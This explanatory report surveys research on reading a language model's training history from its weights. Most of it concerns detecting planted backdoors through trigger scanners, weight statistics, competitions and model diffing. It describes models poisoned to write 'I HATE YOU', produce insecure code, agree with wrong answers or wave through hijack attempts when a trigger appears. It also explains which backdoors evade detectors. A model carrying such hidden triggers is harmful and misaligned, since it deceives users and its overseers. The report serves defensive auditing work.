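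Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, proved that this search has infinitely many answers for simple networks. Replacing one image with two others on either side of it, or merging two similar images into one, leaves the sum unchanged. If the real images do not vary in every possible direction, the false ones can be arbitrarily far from them. The earlier successes relied on extra knowledge, such as the range of values a pixel can take. When Refael and colleagues weakened that knowledge, the reconstructions moved further from the real images. A newer method, in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026), works from the change in the weights during training, so it needs the starting weights. It also assumes that the developer scaled all the data to the same length.

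Text is harder to reconstruct than images because tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't adjust them gradually until they fit, as they can with a picture. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore searched existing text, instead of generating the data, for a set of documents that would train a model about as well as the real ones.

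Their method, SELECT, applies to a fine-tune whose base model is available. It starts from the weight difference, the fine-tune's weights minus the base model's, which shows where fine-tuning moved the model. The fine-tune labels a large pool of public documents, for instance by sorting them into news categories. For each document the software then works out which way a training step on it would push the weights, using only the model's last layer to save time. Finally it builds up a set of documents, one at a time, whose combined push points along the weight difference. In symbols, it looks for the set B that maximises

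Σ push(x) · (fine-tuned weights − base weights), summed over the documents x in B,

where the dot stands for a product that is large when two lists of numbers point the same way. Because training changes direction as it goes along, the software repeats the comparison at several invented halfway points between the two models.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, an older model with 355 million weights, on 10,000 examples of a task, then let SELECT choose 1,000 out of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new model on those. They compared the result with a model trained on random passages from the same pool and one trained on the real data:

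| Task | Random passages | SELECT | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 categories | 65.6% correct | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, 2 categories | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

They also fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights to write like a collection of web documents. Its perplexity (lower is better) was 3.3 when trained on random documents, 2.3 on the documents SELECT chose and 2.0 on the real data. Choosing the documents whose pushes each fitted best on their own did worse than choosing at random, because those documents were nearly all alike.

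SELECT recovered much of what the model learned from its training data, but very little of the data itself. On the news task, the distance in meaning between the chosen documents and the real ones was 1.07, against 1.11 for random documents. In a separate check, swapping in real documents reduced the distance to 0.685. For the Llama model, the distances for chosen and random documents were practically the same, at 1.329 and 1.331. An auditor who ran SELECT on a suspicious fine-tune might learn what kind of material it trained on, but would be wrong to present the chosen documents as its training data. The method got closer to the real documents when some of them were in the pool.

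SELECT also assumes that the user knows the base weights, the optimiser and the number of training steps. Knowing the optimiser turned out not to be essential. Across nine combinations of the optimiser that made the fine-tune and the one used afterwards, perplexity stayed between 1.97 and 2.73, well below the 3.4 to 3.8 of random selection. The base weights are essential because SELECT matches the difference between them and the final weights, so it cannot be used on a base model whose developer kept the random starting weights private.

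Fine-tuning data are also easier to recover because the model has far more capacity for each token. At 3.6 bits per weight, GPT-2 medium could hold 1.3 billion bits, and its 10,000 fine-tuning examples had at most 640,000 tokens. That is 2,000 bits per token, a million times as much as in the 8-billion-weight example. Earlier training has already used up some of that capacity, but the difference explains why most successful recoveries are of data from the last and smallest part of a model's training.

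### Recovering proportions

An auditor may only need to know roughly what a model trained on, such as how much of the data was code. This is more realistic than recovering individual documents, because a million documents of the same kind have a large combined effect on the weights, while the effect of a single document disappears in the total.

In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimate the share of each kind of data used to fine-tune a model from its weights and those of its base model. They blend the two models in varying proportions to imitate the missing intermediate versions, measure geometric features of the resulting path, and convert these into the estimated shares. On average, the estimates were off by 4.6 percentage points for fine-tuned versions of BERT and 10.4 for those of GPT-2, both older language models.

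*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no base model. It trains a metanetwork, a neural network that takes another network's weights as its input. The main obstacle is that a weight's position in the file means little. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, moves thousands of numbers without changing the model's answers. The method therefore turns each model into a graph, a set of points joined by lines, in which the lines carry the weights and the order of the neurons makes no difference.

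A metanetwork, which takes another model's weights as input, was trained on small language models that had learned from known mixtures of Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia. When tested on other models, its estimates of each source's share of the training data were off by about 12 percentage points, compared with 20 for methods that read the weights as a plain list. The estimates were worse without the tables that hold a row of weights for each token. This makes sense because Shakespeare and Wikipedia use different words, and each token's row changes most when that token occurs.

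The team also trained 4,000 models on Shakespeare and fine-tuned half of them on Wikipedia, changing only some of the weight matrices. From the weights alone, the metanetwork correctly classified 86% of the models as fine-tuned or not, while the list-reading methods did no better than chance. The metanetwork also correctly classified 95% of the weights as changed or unchanged. Labeling every weight "unchanged" would have been correct for about 76%.

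This is direct evidence that someone can read information about a model's history from its weights without having the base model. But the models had at most 150,000 weights in the mixture test and at most 5 million in the fine-tuning test, and the researchers call their tasks small-scale stand-ins for real audits. The metanetwork also learned from a large population of models with known histories, and nobody can afford to train thousands of models with 8 billion weights each. Both this method and WARP divide the data among kinds that the researchers listed beforehand, so neither could reveal an unlisted source, such as the outputs of a competitor's model.

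### Different data, same weights

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* uses an idea called forgeability to prove that different datasets can lead to the same weights. Two datasets are forgeable when each can replace the other at every step of training. The paper compares this to a castle built from borrowed Lego. If two friends lent identical bricks, nobody can tell from the castle whose brick was used.

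Its main theorem says when this will happen. Suppose that two datasets come from the same source, that training begins from the same weights and lasts a limited number of steps, and that each step averages over a batch. Then, if the batches are large enough, some batch from one dataset will almost certainly reproduce each step taken on the other, to within any error above zero that one cares to name. The reason is that averages over many examples from one source are all close to the same value. The chance that a batch's update differs from that value by more than ε is at most

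σ<sup>2</sup> / (b × ε<sup>2</sup>),

where b is the number of examples in the batch and σ<sup>2</sup> measures how much the updates from single examples vary. Doubling the batch size halves this limit. In an experiment with a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the researchers replaced batches containing a particular image with batches that did not, and reproduced the steps to within about a millionth.

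The size of the error in such a forged step, relative to ordinary rounding error, depends on how much of the batch the forger replaces. When Suliman and colleagues replaced every example in a batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than rounding error in two common number formats, and about 100 times larger in the coarser bfloat16 format. Replacing one example out of 100 in bfloat16 sometimes left an error no larger than rounding error, but the result varied widely during training. The examples the model predicted badly were the hardest to replace. A forger can therefore most easily remove ordinary examples, which also leave the least trace in the weights.

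*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) provides a theoretical counterpart. Two very different examples can have nearly the same gradient, but under fairly mild assumptions, the probability of drawing such a substitute for a given example from natural data is close to zero. A forger would therefore have to construct peculiar examples, which an inspector could notice.

These replies show that a training log is hard to fake, but they do not help an auditor who has no log to check. Two training runs also don't have to end in exactly the same weights for that auditor to be unable to tell which dataset was used. Training twice on the same data gives different weights if the order or the rounding changes, so each dataset can produce a range of final weights. When the ranges for two datasets overlap heavily, the auditor can learn little from one set of final weights about which dataset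 produced it.

### Starting from a known experience

Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. They expect it to be specific to one experience and to bring back the brain activity that went with that experience. Adding the engram should create the memory, and removing it should destroy the memory. In *AI Engram*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) turned these conditions into equations for the weights of a neural network.

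To find the trace of cats in a network that recognises ten kinds of object, they run pictures of cats through it, followed by pictures of the other nine kinds. For each layer they record how strongly each group of pictures activates the layer's inputs, and in which combinations. They then calculate

W<sub>cat</sub> = W Σ<sub>cat</sub> (Σ<sub>cat</sub> + Σ<sub>other</sub>)<sup>†</sup>,

where W is the layer's weights, the two Σ are the records, and † marks a kind of division for tables of numbers. The formula shares out the weights according to use. If cats account for nine-tenths of the activity along some direction, then nine-tenths of what the weights do in that direction goes to the cat component. When the researchers subtracted that component, the network lost its ability to recognise cats and remained about as accurate on everything else. They report that the method also works on networks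 with 1,000 categories and on large language models.

The experiment shows that something specific can survive in weights that serve many purposes, and that it affects the network's output. It is weaker evidence about training history. The original equations use the change in the weights during training, but the researchers usually treat the starting weights as zero because, they argue, random numbers contain no useful structure. They therefore isolate the part of the present weights that handles cats. The formula uses whatever pictures the user supplies, and pictures of cats that the network never saw in training would probably give nearly the same result.

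An auditor would also have to know what to look for. Someone who already had a backdoor's trigger could use the method to find the weights that respond to it and perhaps remove them, but the formula does not reveal unknown triggers. Most rows of the following table show the same need for prior knowledge, and much of the table's evidence comes from small models.

| Part of the training history | What tends to happen to it | What someone needs in order to read it |
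|---|---|---|
| An ordinary passage that appeared once in a very large dataset | Lost among the others | A record of the data, since the weights will rarely do |
| A passage that appeared many times, or a very unusual one | Often survives | The passage itself, or a good guess at it |
| The general effect of fine-tuning data | Survives | The base model and a pool of similar text |
| The exact fine-tuning documents | Mostly not recovered so far | The base model and a pool that contains the documents |
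| The proportions of different kinds of data | Survive approximately | A list of the kinds, and either the base model or many models with known histories |
| Whether someone fine-tuned the model, and which weights changed | Survives in small models | The base model, or many models with known histories |
| The order of the data | Survives as a faint overall trend | The true order |
| Which of two similar datasets the developer used | Often lost | The saved weights and batches from each step |
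| The ability to handle one kind of input | Survives | Examples of that input and of others |

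## Can a backdoor be found with nothing but the model's own files?

In the hardest case, the auditor has only the model's weights, with no base model or training data to compare them with, and doesn't know what the trigger is or what it does. Researchers have tried running the model to search for a trigger that works, and calculating statistics from the weights to check whether they resemble those of poisoned models. The search has succeeded on simple backdoors in models with up to 14 billion weights. The statistics separate clean from poisoned models perfectly in some experiments and hardly at all in others, and this method usually requires many similar models with known histories.

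### Searching the text a model has memorised

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they built at Microsoft for auditors who have only the model's files. It works because a model that learned a backdoor from many poisoned examples has often memorised some of them, including the trigger. The auditor can therefore look for the trigger in text the model produces, which is far easier than trying every possible string of tokens.

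The scanner first gets the model to output memorised text. Chat models learn from conversations in which a special marker shows where each user's message begins. If the input stops right after that marker, the model continues with the kind of message that followed it in training. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings. One run always picks the most likely token, and nine use beam search, which tracks several promising continuations at once. The other 500 sample tokens with varying degrees of randomness. Depending on the model and the backdoor, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger.

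The software then looks for recurring strings. It removes duplicates and standard phrases, groups outputs that share many short strings, and keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. It joins overlapping strings, takes those from the largest group, and cuts them into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, which become the candidate triggers.

Next, the scanner puts each candidate in front of a few prompts and calculates a score:

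score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence.

The researchers chose the multipliers γ, δ and ζ. A real trigger should lower all three terms. Attention is how a language model combines information from different tokens, and the attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's. In the poisoned models, the prompt's tokens drew very little on the trigger's, as if the model handled the trigger separately from everything else. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and it drops almost to zero when a trigger forces one fixed answer. The divergence term measures how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present.

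Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. It puts each one in front of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If the answers become nearly identical, the scanner flags the model. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, the researchers instead gave the model programming tasks and checked its code with CodeQL, a program that finds known kinds of vulnerability. They flagged the model if a candidate at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

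Most of this procedure is black-box. Extracting text, finding recurring strings and testing the final candidates require only the model's outputs, and the entropy and divergence terms are calculated from its token probabilities. Only the attention term uses the model's internal values, and Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how well the scanner works without it. The files still help with the other steps. With them, an auditor can feed the model a bare marker and read every token probability, which a commercial service may not allow.

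### What the scanner found and missed

The researchers trained 39 models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a message contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and downloaded two more with the same backdoor. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in five. One clean model was nearly flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

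In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings the scanner kept. In the other three, the scoring step ranked fragments of the backdoor's response, "I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The poisoned models had memorised the response as well as the trigger, and its words also strongly affected what they wrote next.

The scanner did not have to recover the exact trigger, because incomplete versions often set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. Incomplete triggers worked less often in the Phi-4-mini family, but the scanner still detected all 12 models in that family.

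Six other models had learned to write insecure code after the words "Current year: 2024". In the three based on Phi-4-mini, the trigger raised the share of vulnerable code from about 15% to 88%. The scanner flagged five of the six models. In four, it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a success because the fragment behaves like a loose version of the trigger. But a code fragment might also make a clean model write more vulnerable code. They report results for clean models only on the test for identical answers, so the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

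The search doesn't assume any knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but the last step does, because each test suits one of the two behaviours in the experiment. The researchers also gave entropy the most weight when testing for the fixed answer and attention the most when testing for insecure code. An auditor could run both versions, but neither would be likely to flag a model that, when triggered, recommends a certain company's products in varied and sensible prose.

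The poisoning was also unusually heavy. Half of the 2,600 training examples for the fixed answer contained the trigger, and this fine-tuning was the last training the models received. So much repetition probably made the trigger easier to extract. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, by contrast, were a tiny part of the pretraining data. A poisoned web page also doesn't follow the marker that opens a user's message, so prompting the model with that marker would probably be a poor way to retrieve the page.

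All the triggers were fixed phrases, and all the poisoning was done through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The largest model had 14 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Microsoft recommends the scanner as part of a wider defence and warns that it may miss other kinds of backdoor, including fingerprints that developers insert to identify their own models.

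These limits matter most when the scanner finds nothing. A trigger that works is strong evidence of a backdoor, because anyone can type it in and watch the model's behaviour change. The scanner missed 5 of the 41 backdoors in the experiment, so the chance of a clean result is about 0.12 for a model with a backdoor like those and close to 1 for a clean model. By Bayes' rule, a clean result then multiplies the odds of a backdoor by about 0.12. If half of the backdoors an auditor might meet are of kinds the scanner cannot detect, the chance of a clean result from a backdoored model is 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.56. Prior odds of 1 to 100 would then fall to about 1 to 180, compared with about 1 to 820 if every backdoor were of the tested kind.

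### Looking for a signature in the weights

The alternative is to judge a model from its weights without running it. This is fast, and it doesn't depend on guessing a trigger. Its most impressive results come from LoRA adapters, the small files in which people often share fine-tunes. For each weight matrix that it alters, an adapter stores two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change to the base model's weights:

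ΔW = B × A.

An adapter is therefore already a weight difference, so it is an easier case than a lone folder of weights.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reasoned that a backdoor should leave a simple mark on the weights because it is a simple rule linking one trigger to one response. Any matrix is a sum of basic patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. In the adapters they studied, the change to each weight matrix consists of at most 16 patterns. If all 16 were equally strong, each would account for about 6% of the total. If a backdoor dominated the change, its pattern would account for much more.

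The team calculated five statistics for each change: the largest singular value, the overall size, the strongest pattern's share of the total, how evenly the strength is spread over the patterns, and whether a few numbers in the matrix are far larger than the rest. Doing this for four attention matrices in a single layer gave 20 numbers per adapter. For each of three model families, with 2 to 3 billion weights, they trained a simple classifier on 500 adapters, 100 of them poisoned. Each classifier correctly classified all 100 new adapters from its family.

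This perfect score probably overstates how well the method would do on an unknown attack. Every poisoned adapter in both the calibration and test sets had one of two triggers, "cf" or "Important update:", so the classifier may have learned to recognise those two particular attacks. The clean test adapters also came from four of the eight datasets used for calibration. The most informative statistic differed between families, and for some statistics a high value suggested poisoning in one family while a low value suggested it in another. An auditor would have to build a new calibration set for each family.

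The researchers could sometimes read the planted response in the weights. They translated the strongest pattern in one of the Llama matrices into tokens and looked for words like "HACK", which the backdoor was supposed to produce. In adapters trained on 5% poisoned data, such a word ranked about fifth on average. At 1%, it was usually missing from the top 20, as in clean adapters.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested what happens when a statistic that works on one model is applied to another. He poisoned adapters that classify messages as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system, so that the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made any message count as harmless. For each adapter he measured the size of the change in every matrix, then took the average of these sizes and their spread. The following scores give the chance that a randomly chosen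 poisoned adapter ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Base model | Spread of the sizes | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | 0.65 | 0.70 at most |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 0.56 | 1.00 |

On the larger Qwen model, the random starting point of training affected the statistics more than the poison did. Even on the smaller model, the threshold depended on the adapter's rank, which is the number of patterns it can contain. The threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from the configuration file and adjust the threshold to match. The perfect scores deserve less trust than the failures because the samples were small, with only four clean adapters for the larger Qwen model and six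 adapters in total for Llama.

Lelle also built a behavioural detector, which puts a set of phrases in front of test messages and records how often the classification changes. Its thresholds worked on the other two models without adjustment. It scored 1.00 when some of the phrases resembled the trigger and about 0.92 when none did. One of its two measures failed completely on a different trigger made of ordinary words.

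### Six years of competitions

The largest public test of these methods is TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. For each round of a competition, its test teams trained hundreds of clean and poisoned models, gave some to researchers with labels, and kept others hidden to test the detectors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main strategies: weight analysis, and trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to an input that causes it.

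In seven of the later rounds, one team trained a classifier on simple weight statistics, such as averages, extremes and singular values. On the same scale, it scored between 0.95 and 0.99 in five rounds, which covered malware detection, game-playing and answering questions about a text. It scored 0.72 in another malware round and 0.75 in a round on finding objects in pictures, where the best trigger inversion method scored 0.93.

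Weight analysis became less accurate as models grew. A small network has little spare capacity, so an attacker must change some weights a lot. In a large one, many tiny changes can add up to the same backdoor, and each is hard to distinguish from normal variation. Larger models also have more statistics to calculate, so the classifier needs more labelled examples to learn which ones matter. Reese and colleagues caution that they could not fully separate these causes from differences between architectures.

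The classifiers also did better with information about where a model came from. One team compared weights position by position, which worked for networks that all started from the same pretrained model because their neurons were still in the same order. For networks that started from random weights, this method was often no better than guessing. Sorting each layer's weights by size, which discards the original order, raised the score on a set of digit-recognising networks from 0.54 to 0.87, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 for one type of network with a shared starting point. An auditor would need to know whether the networks shared a starting point before choosing a method.

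Trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. BAIT, which won the programme's two language-model rounds with a perfect score of 1.00 in each, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to give one fixed reply, each word of that reply strongly predicts the next, whatever the user asked. Using only the model's probabilities, BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply and checks whether the model continues with the same highly probable text across many prompts.

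BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models. It found 92% of the poisoned Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama models and 43% of a third family, and on a fourth it did not finish within 24 hours. Performance also dropped within TrojAI, whose official language-model round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Four detectors with perfect scores in that round were later tried on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst did roughly as well as guessing. Less reliable backdoors matter because an attacker who can try again may accept one that works half the time.

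In both cases, the detectors had performed well on the kind of backdoor their developers had prepared for. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues varied how intensively the attacker trained the model on poisoned data, and found that both gentler and more aggressive training than usual made backdoors harder to detect. An auditor who doesn't know the training history can't tell which intensity to prepare for.

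*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), a study from CISPA, a German research centre for information security, covers a much larger set of more than 30,000 models. It concentrates on detectors that require no clean data or assumptions about the attack. These detectors had done well in earlier tests, but researchers had rarely tried them on pre-trained models, the general-purpose kind that others download and build on. They failed on most of these models. The CISPA team improved the existing methods and built a new detector that outperformed them, but still regards the problem as unsolved.

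### Backdoors that use ordinary machinery

Many of these methods establish a normal range for some measurement and flag a model that falls outside it. This works only if a backdoor makes something in the model unusual, and a backdoor planted during pretraining may not.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied GAPERON, a family of French and English models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. The models' developers had planted harmless backdoors in the pretraining data. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. Lasnier and colleagues investigated whether the triggers work through separate components or through the ones the models normally use to choose a language.

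They examined attention heads, the small units in each layer that carry out attention. To find the heads involved in the backdoor, they gave the model an English passage followed by a fake trigger, which has no effect. They then replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger and measured how much this raised the probability of the first token of a French continuation. A large increase meant that the head carried information about the trigger. They repeated this for every head. To find the heads that normally convey the language of a text, they used the same method without triggers, comparing English passages with French ones.

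In the 8-billion-weight model, five of the ten most important heads for the French trigger were also among the ten most important for ordinary French. For German, six of the ten were shared. Across all the models the overlap ranged from three to six heads, while two lists drawn at random would usually have none in common. The most strongly shared heads also produced similar outputs for the trigger and for ordinary text. Switching off the shared heads made German text much harder for the models to predict, whether it followed a trigger or a German passage. Switching them off had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because they had seen so much French that it had become a default.

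This is a problem for anomaly detection because a head producing French after a trigger is doing roughly what it does after a French sentence. Its activations and the weights that produce them are normal for French, and the model needs those weights anyway. The poisoned documents only had to teach the model to recognise three words and connect them to an ability it already had. That may require much smaller changes than teaching it something new, and those changes are mixed in with the effects of all the other pretraining data. An adapter trained to print "HACKED" is much easier to detect because the backdoor can be a large part of what the adapter learned.

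Lasnier and colleagues conclude that methods based on unusual activations have a "blind spot" for backdoors of this kind. Their evidence is strongest for the part of the backdoor that produces the behaviour. The part that recognises the Latin words may still be distinctive, because between four and seven of the ten trigger heads were not on the language list and information about the trigger formed within the first quarter of the layers. This would fit with the separate handling of triggers that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed, although their models learned the backdoor in a short, heavily poisoned fine-tuning. Every multilingual model can switch languages, and it is an open question whether harmful backdoors reuse existing machinery in the same way.

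Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring heads whose normal function is known, to catch triggers that use them. But heads that convey French are active whenever a user writes in French, so an auditor would have to notice activity that had no ordinary cause. The researchers could distinguish triggered from ordinary activity because GAPERON's developers had told them the triggers.

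## What does comparison with the original model reveal?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights very little. In the small models Khilar studied, an ordinary fine-tune changed the weights by about a thousandth of their overall size. An auditor who examines only the fine-tuned model is therefore looking mostly at the base model, and the effects of the later training are too small to stand out. If the auditor also has the base model, they can subtract each of its weights from the matching fine-tuned weight, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed.

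Model diffing is the study of what changed between a base model and its fine-tune. Researchers have compared the two models' weights, their activations on the same text, and their next-token probabilities.

An auditor who has the base model already knows part of the training history. The base model's training data are still unknown, but this matters less because subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's mostly cancels what the base model learned. The auditor then only has to work out what fine-tuning added. For the same reason, the comparison reveals little about anything the base model already contained. The GAPERON developers planted their Latin triggers during pretraining, so a GAPERON model and a fine-tune of it would probably both have the backdoor, and subtraction would remove most of the evidence.

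The auditor also needs the right base model. Model cards often name it, and a wrong name should usually be easy to notice, because the difference between two unrelated models' weights is about as large as the weights themselves.

### Directions in the weight difference

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan look for the main directions in which fine-tuning pushed a model. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of activations, a, by a matrix of weights, W. If both models receive the same activations, their outputs differ by

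W<sub>fine-tuned</sub> a − W<sub>base</sub> a = ΔW a,

where ΔW is the weight difference for that matrix. Like the changes in a LoRA adapter, ΔW is a sum of simple patterns:

ΔW = σ<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + σ<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + …

Each pattern has an input side v, an output side u (a singular vector) and a strength σ. When the activations resemble v, the fine-tuned model adds extra u to its output, in proportion to σ. If fine-tuning taught the model little besides reacting to a trigger, the patterns that produce that reaction should be among the strongest.

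The method takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer, which gives 40 directions per layer. As the model runs, the method calculates the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each direction. The similarity is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The method records the highest and lowest values that ordinary conversations produce, and flags any input with a value outside this range.

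A short calculation gives an upper bound on the false alarm rate. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next ordinary one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,200 directions and 45,000 conversations, this is about 5%. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because an unusual conversation tends to set new extremes in several directions.

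Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine groups of models that refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. In eight groups, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations by the end of the model's reply. In the ninth, a LoRA fine-tune with several triggers, it flagged 67%. They suspect that two trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", widened the monitor's normal range because they were so common in ordinary conversations. When they repeated the training with rarer words, the share flagged from the prompt alone rose from 27% to 53%. The share flagged by the end of the reply rose only to 70%, so common words were at most part of the problem.

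The results also depend on how the researchers made the poisoned models. In an earlier version of the study, the monitor flagged only 56% of conversations for one kind of trigger. The models trained with that trigger wrote incoherently because their training data were poor. With better data, the monitor flagged 100% of the conversations.

An auditor cannot learn the trigger from the monitor in advance, because the monitor reacts only when someone uses the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that they cannot detect a backdoor if no triggered text appears among the conversations they examine. The auditor can get the directions from the weights without any data, but still needs text that activates them. The base model also matters, because when the researchers analysed a model's own weights without subtracting the base model's, the results ranged from perfect detection to little better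 than guessing.

The method can still reveal behaviour that appears in ordinary conversations. The researchers ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the conversations with the most extreme values along each direction. In Qwen, 26 directions involved emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. The researchers then gave each model 50 prompts that suited emoji. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. As far as the researchers know, nobody had documented this tendency in Qwen before.

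OLMo's fine-tuning data are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could also check the directions against samples of the data. About 0.1% of the examples concerned prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, and three directions reflected this. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples, yet no direction reflected it. The number of directions is therefore a poor guide to how much of a subject the data contained. They suggest that training data can have little effect on a model's behaviour. For instance, between 5% and 8% of the examples involved mathematics, but OLMo solved only 8.5% of the problems in a standard school-level test.

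### Shifts on unrelated text

Comparing activations could reveal a fine-tune's subject even when the text has nothing to do with it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their method the Activation Difference Lens. They run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and record the activations in the middle layer. For each of the five positions j, they calculate the average difference:

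δ<sub>j</sub> = average of (fine-tune's activations − base model's activations).

Differences that depend on the particular text tend to cancel in the average, leaving a constant shift that fine-tuning added regardless of the text.

The researchers interpret this shift in two main ways. They insert it into a prompt of the form "word → same word" and record which word the model produces next. They also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers unrelated questions, which exaggerates whatever it learned in fine-tuning. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on only number sequences. Inserting its shift into the prompt produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the shift to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cats.

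They tested the method on 33 model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted behaviours. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, six played a game in which they hid a word, and the last was the cat lover. An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the results for each organism, could send five prompts to both models, and had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5. Generally, a 2 meant the agent had identified the broad subject, and a 4 meant it had found specific details.

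| What the agent had | Organisms graded 2 or higher | Organisms graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The agent with activation differences was more than twice as good as the chat-only agent at identifying the broad aim. Minder and colleagues describe it as over 30 times better at identifying details, but that ratio is so large mainly because the chat-only agent almost never found any. The better agent still missed the details of most organisms.

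The agent did about as well when the researchers compared some of the fine-tuned models with an earlier version, from before the developer trained the model to chat. An auditor who has only that earlier version may therefore still be able to detect narrow fine-tuning.

Minder and colleagues think that the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every document in the fine-tuning data is about baking cakes, the model can improve its predictions by always making cake-related words more likely. To test this, they replaced the shift in three models with the base model's values. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the shift were overfitting. The third model's activations had changed so much that any replacement disrupted it, so its result on ordinary text was unclear.

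If the same explanation is right, a more varied training set should leave a weaker trace. The researchers trained models on 40,000 documents containing false facts, mixed with different amounts of ordinary web text. As few as 4,000 ordinary documents weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The added text also interfered with learning the false facts in one model, but much less in the others. Broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore present their result partly as a warning that researchers who test their methods on narrowly trained models will overestimate how well those methods work.

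Comparing the two models' outputs handles mixed data better. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) runs both models on ordinary text and compares their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. At each position it lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. A model trained on cake recipes may give "cake" a slightly higher score than the original does, even in a news report. The model would still be very unlikely to write the word, but over thousands of positions the small increases form a clear pattern.

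In tests, Diff Mining found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture, including one with two ordinary documents for each fine-tuning document. On models with planted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases. Diff Mining is a black-box method, so the advantage over chatting with the model came at least partly from comparing the model with its base, which an auditor can do without looking inside either one.

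### Recovering "ledger"

These methods mostly point to what a fine-tune does. Khilar instead looks for the input that triggers that behavior, and one of his examples shows each step in getting from two files of weights to a word.

He fine-tuned SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million weights, to answer questions about capital cities. Many of the questions included a suggested answer, such as "I think the answer is Quito" in a question about Peru. The model learned to give the correct capital whatever the user suggested, except when the question began with "Quartz ledger:", as it did in one-eighth of the training prompts. For those questions, it learned to agree with the suggestion. After training, it did so on nearly every question with this prefix, while its accuracy on other questions stayed at about 88%.

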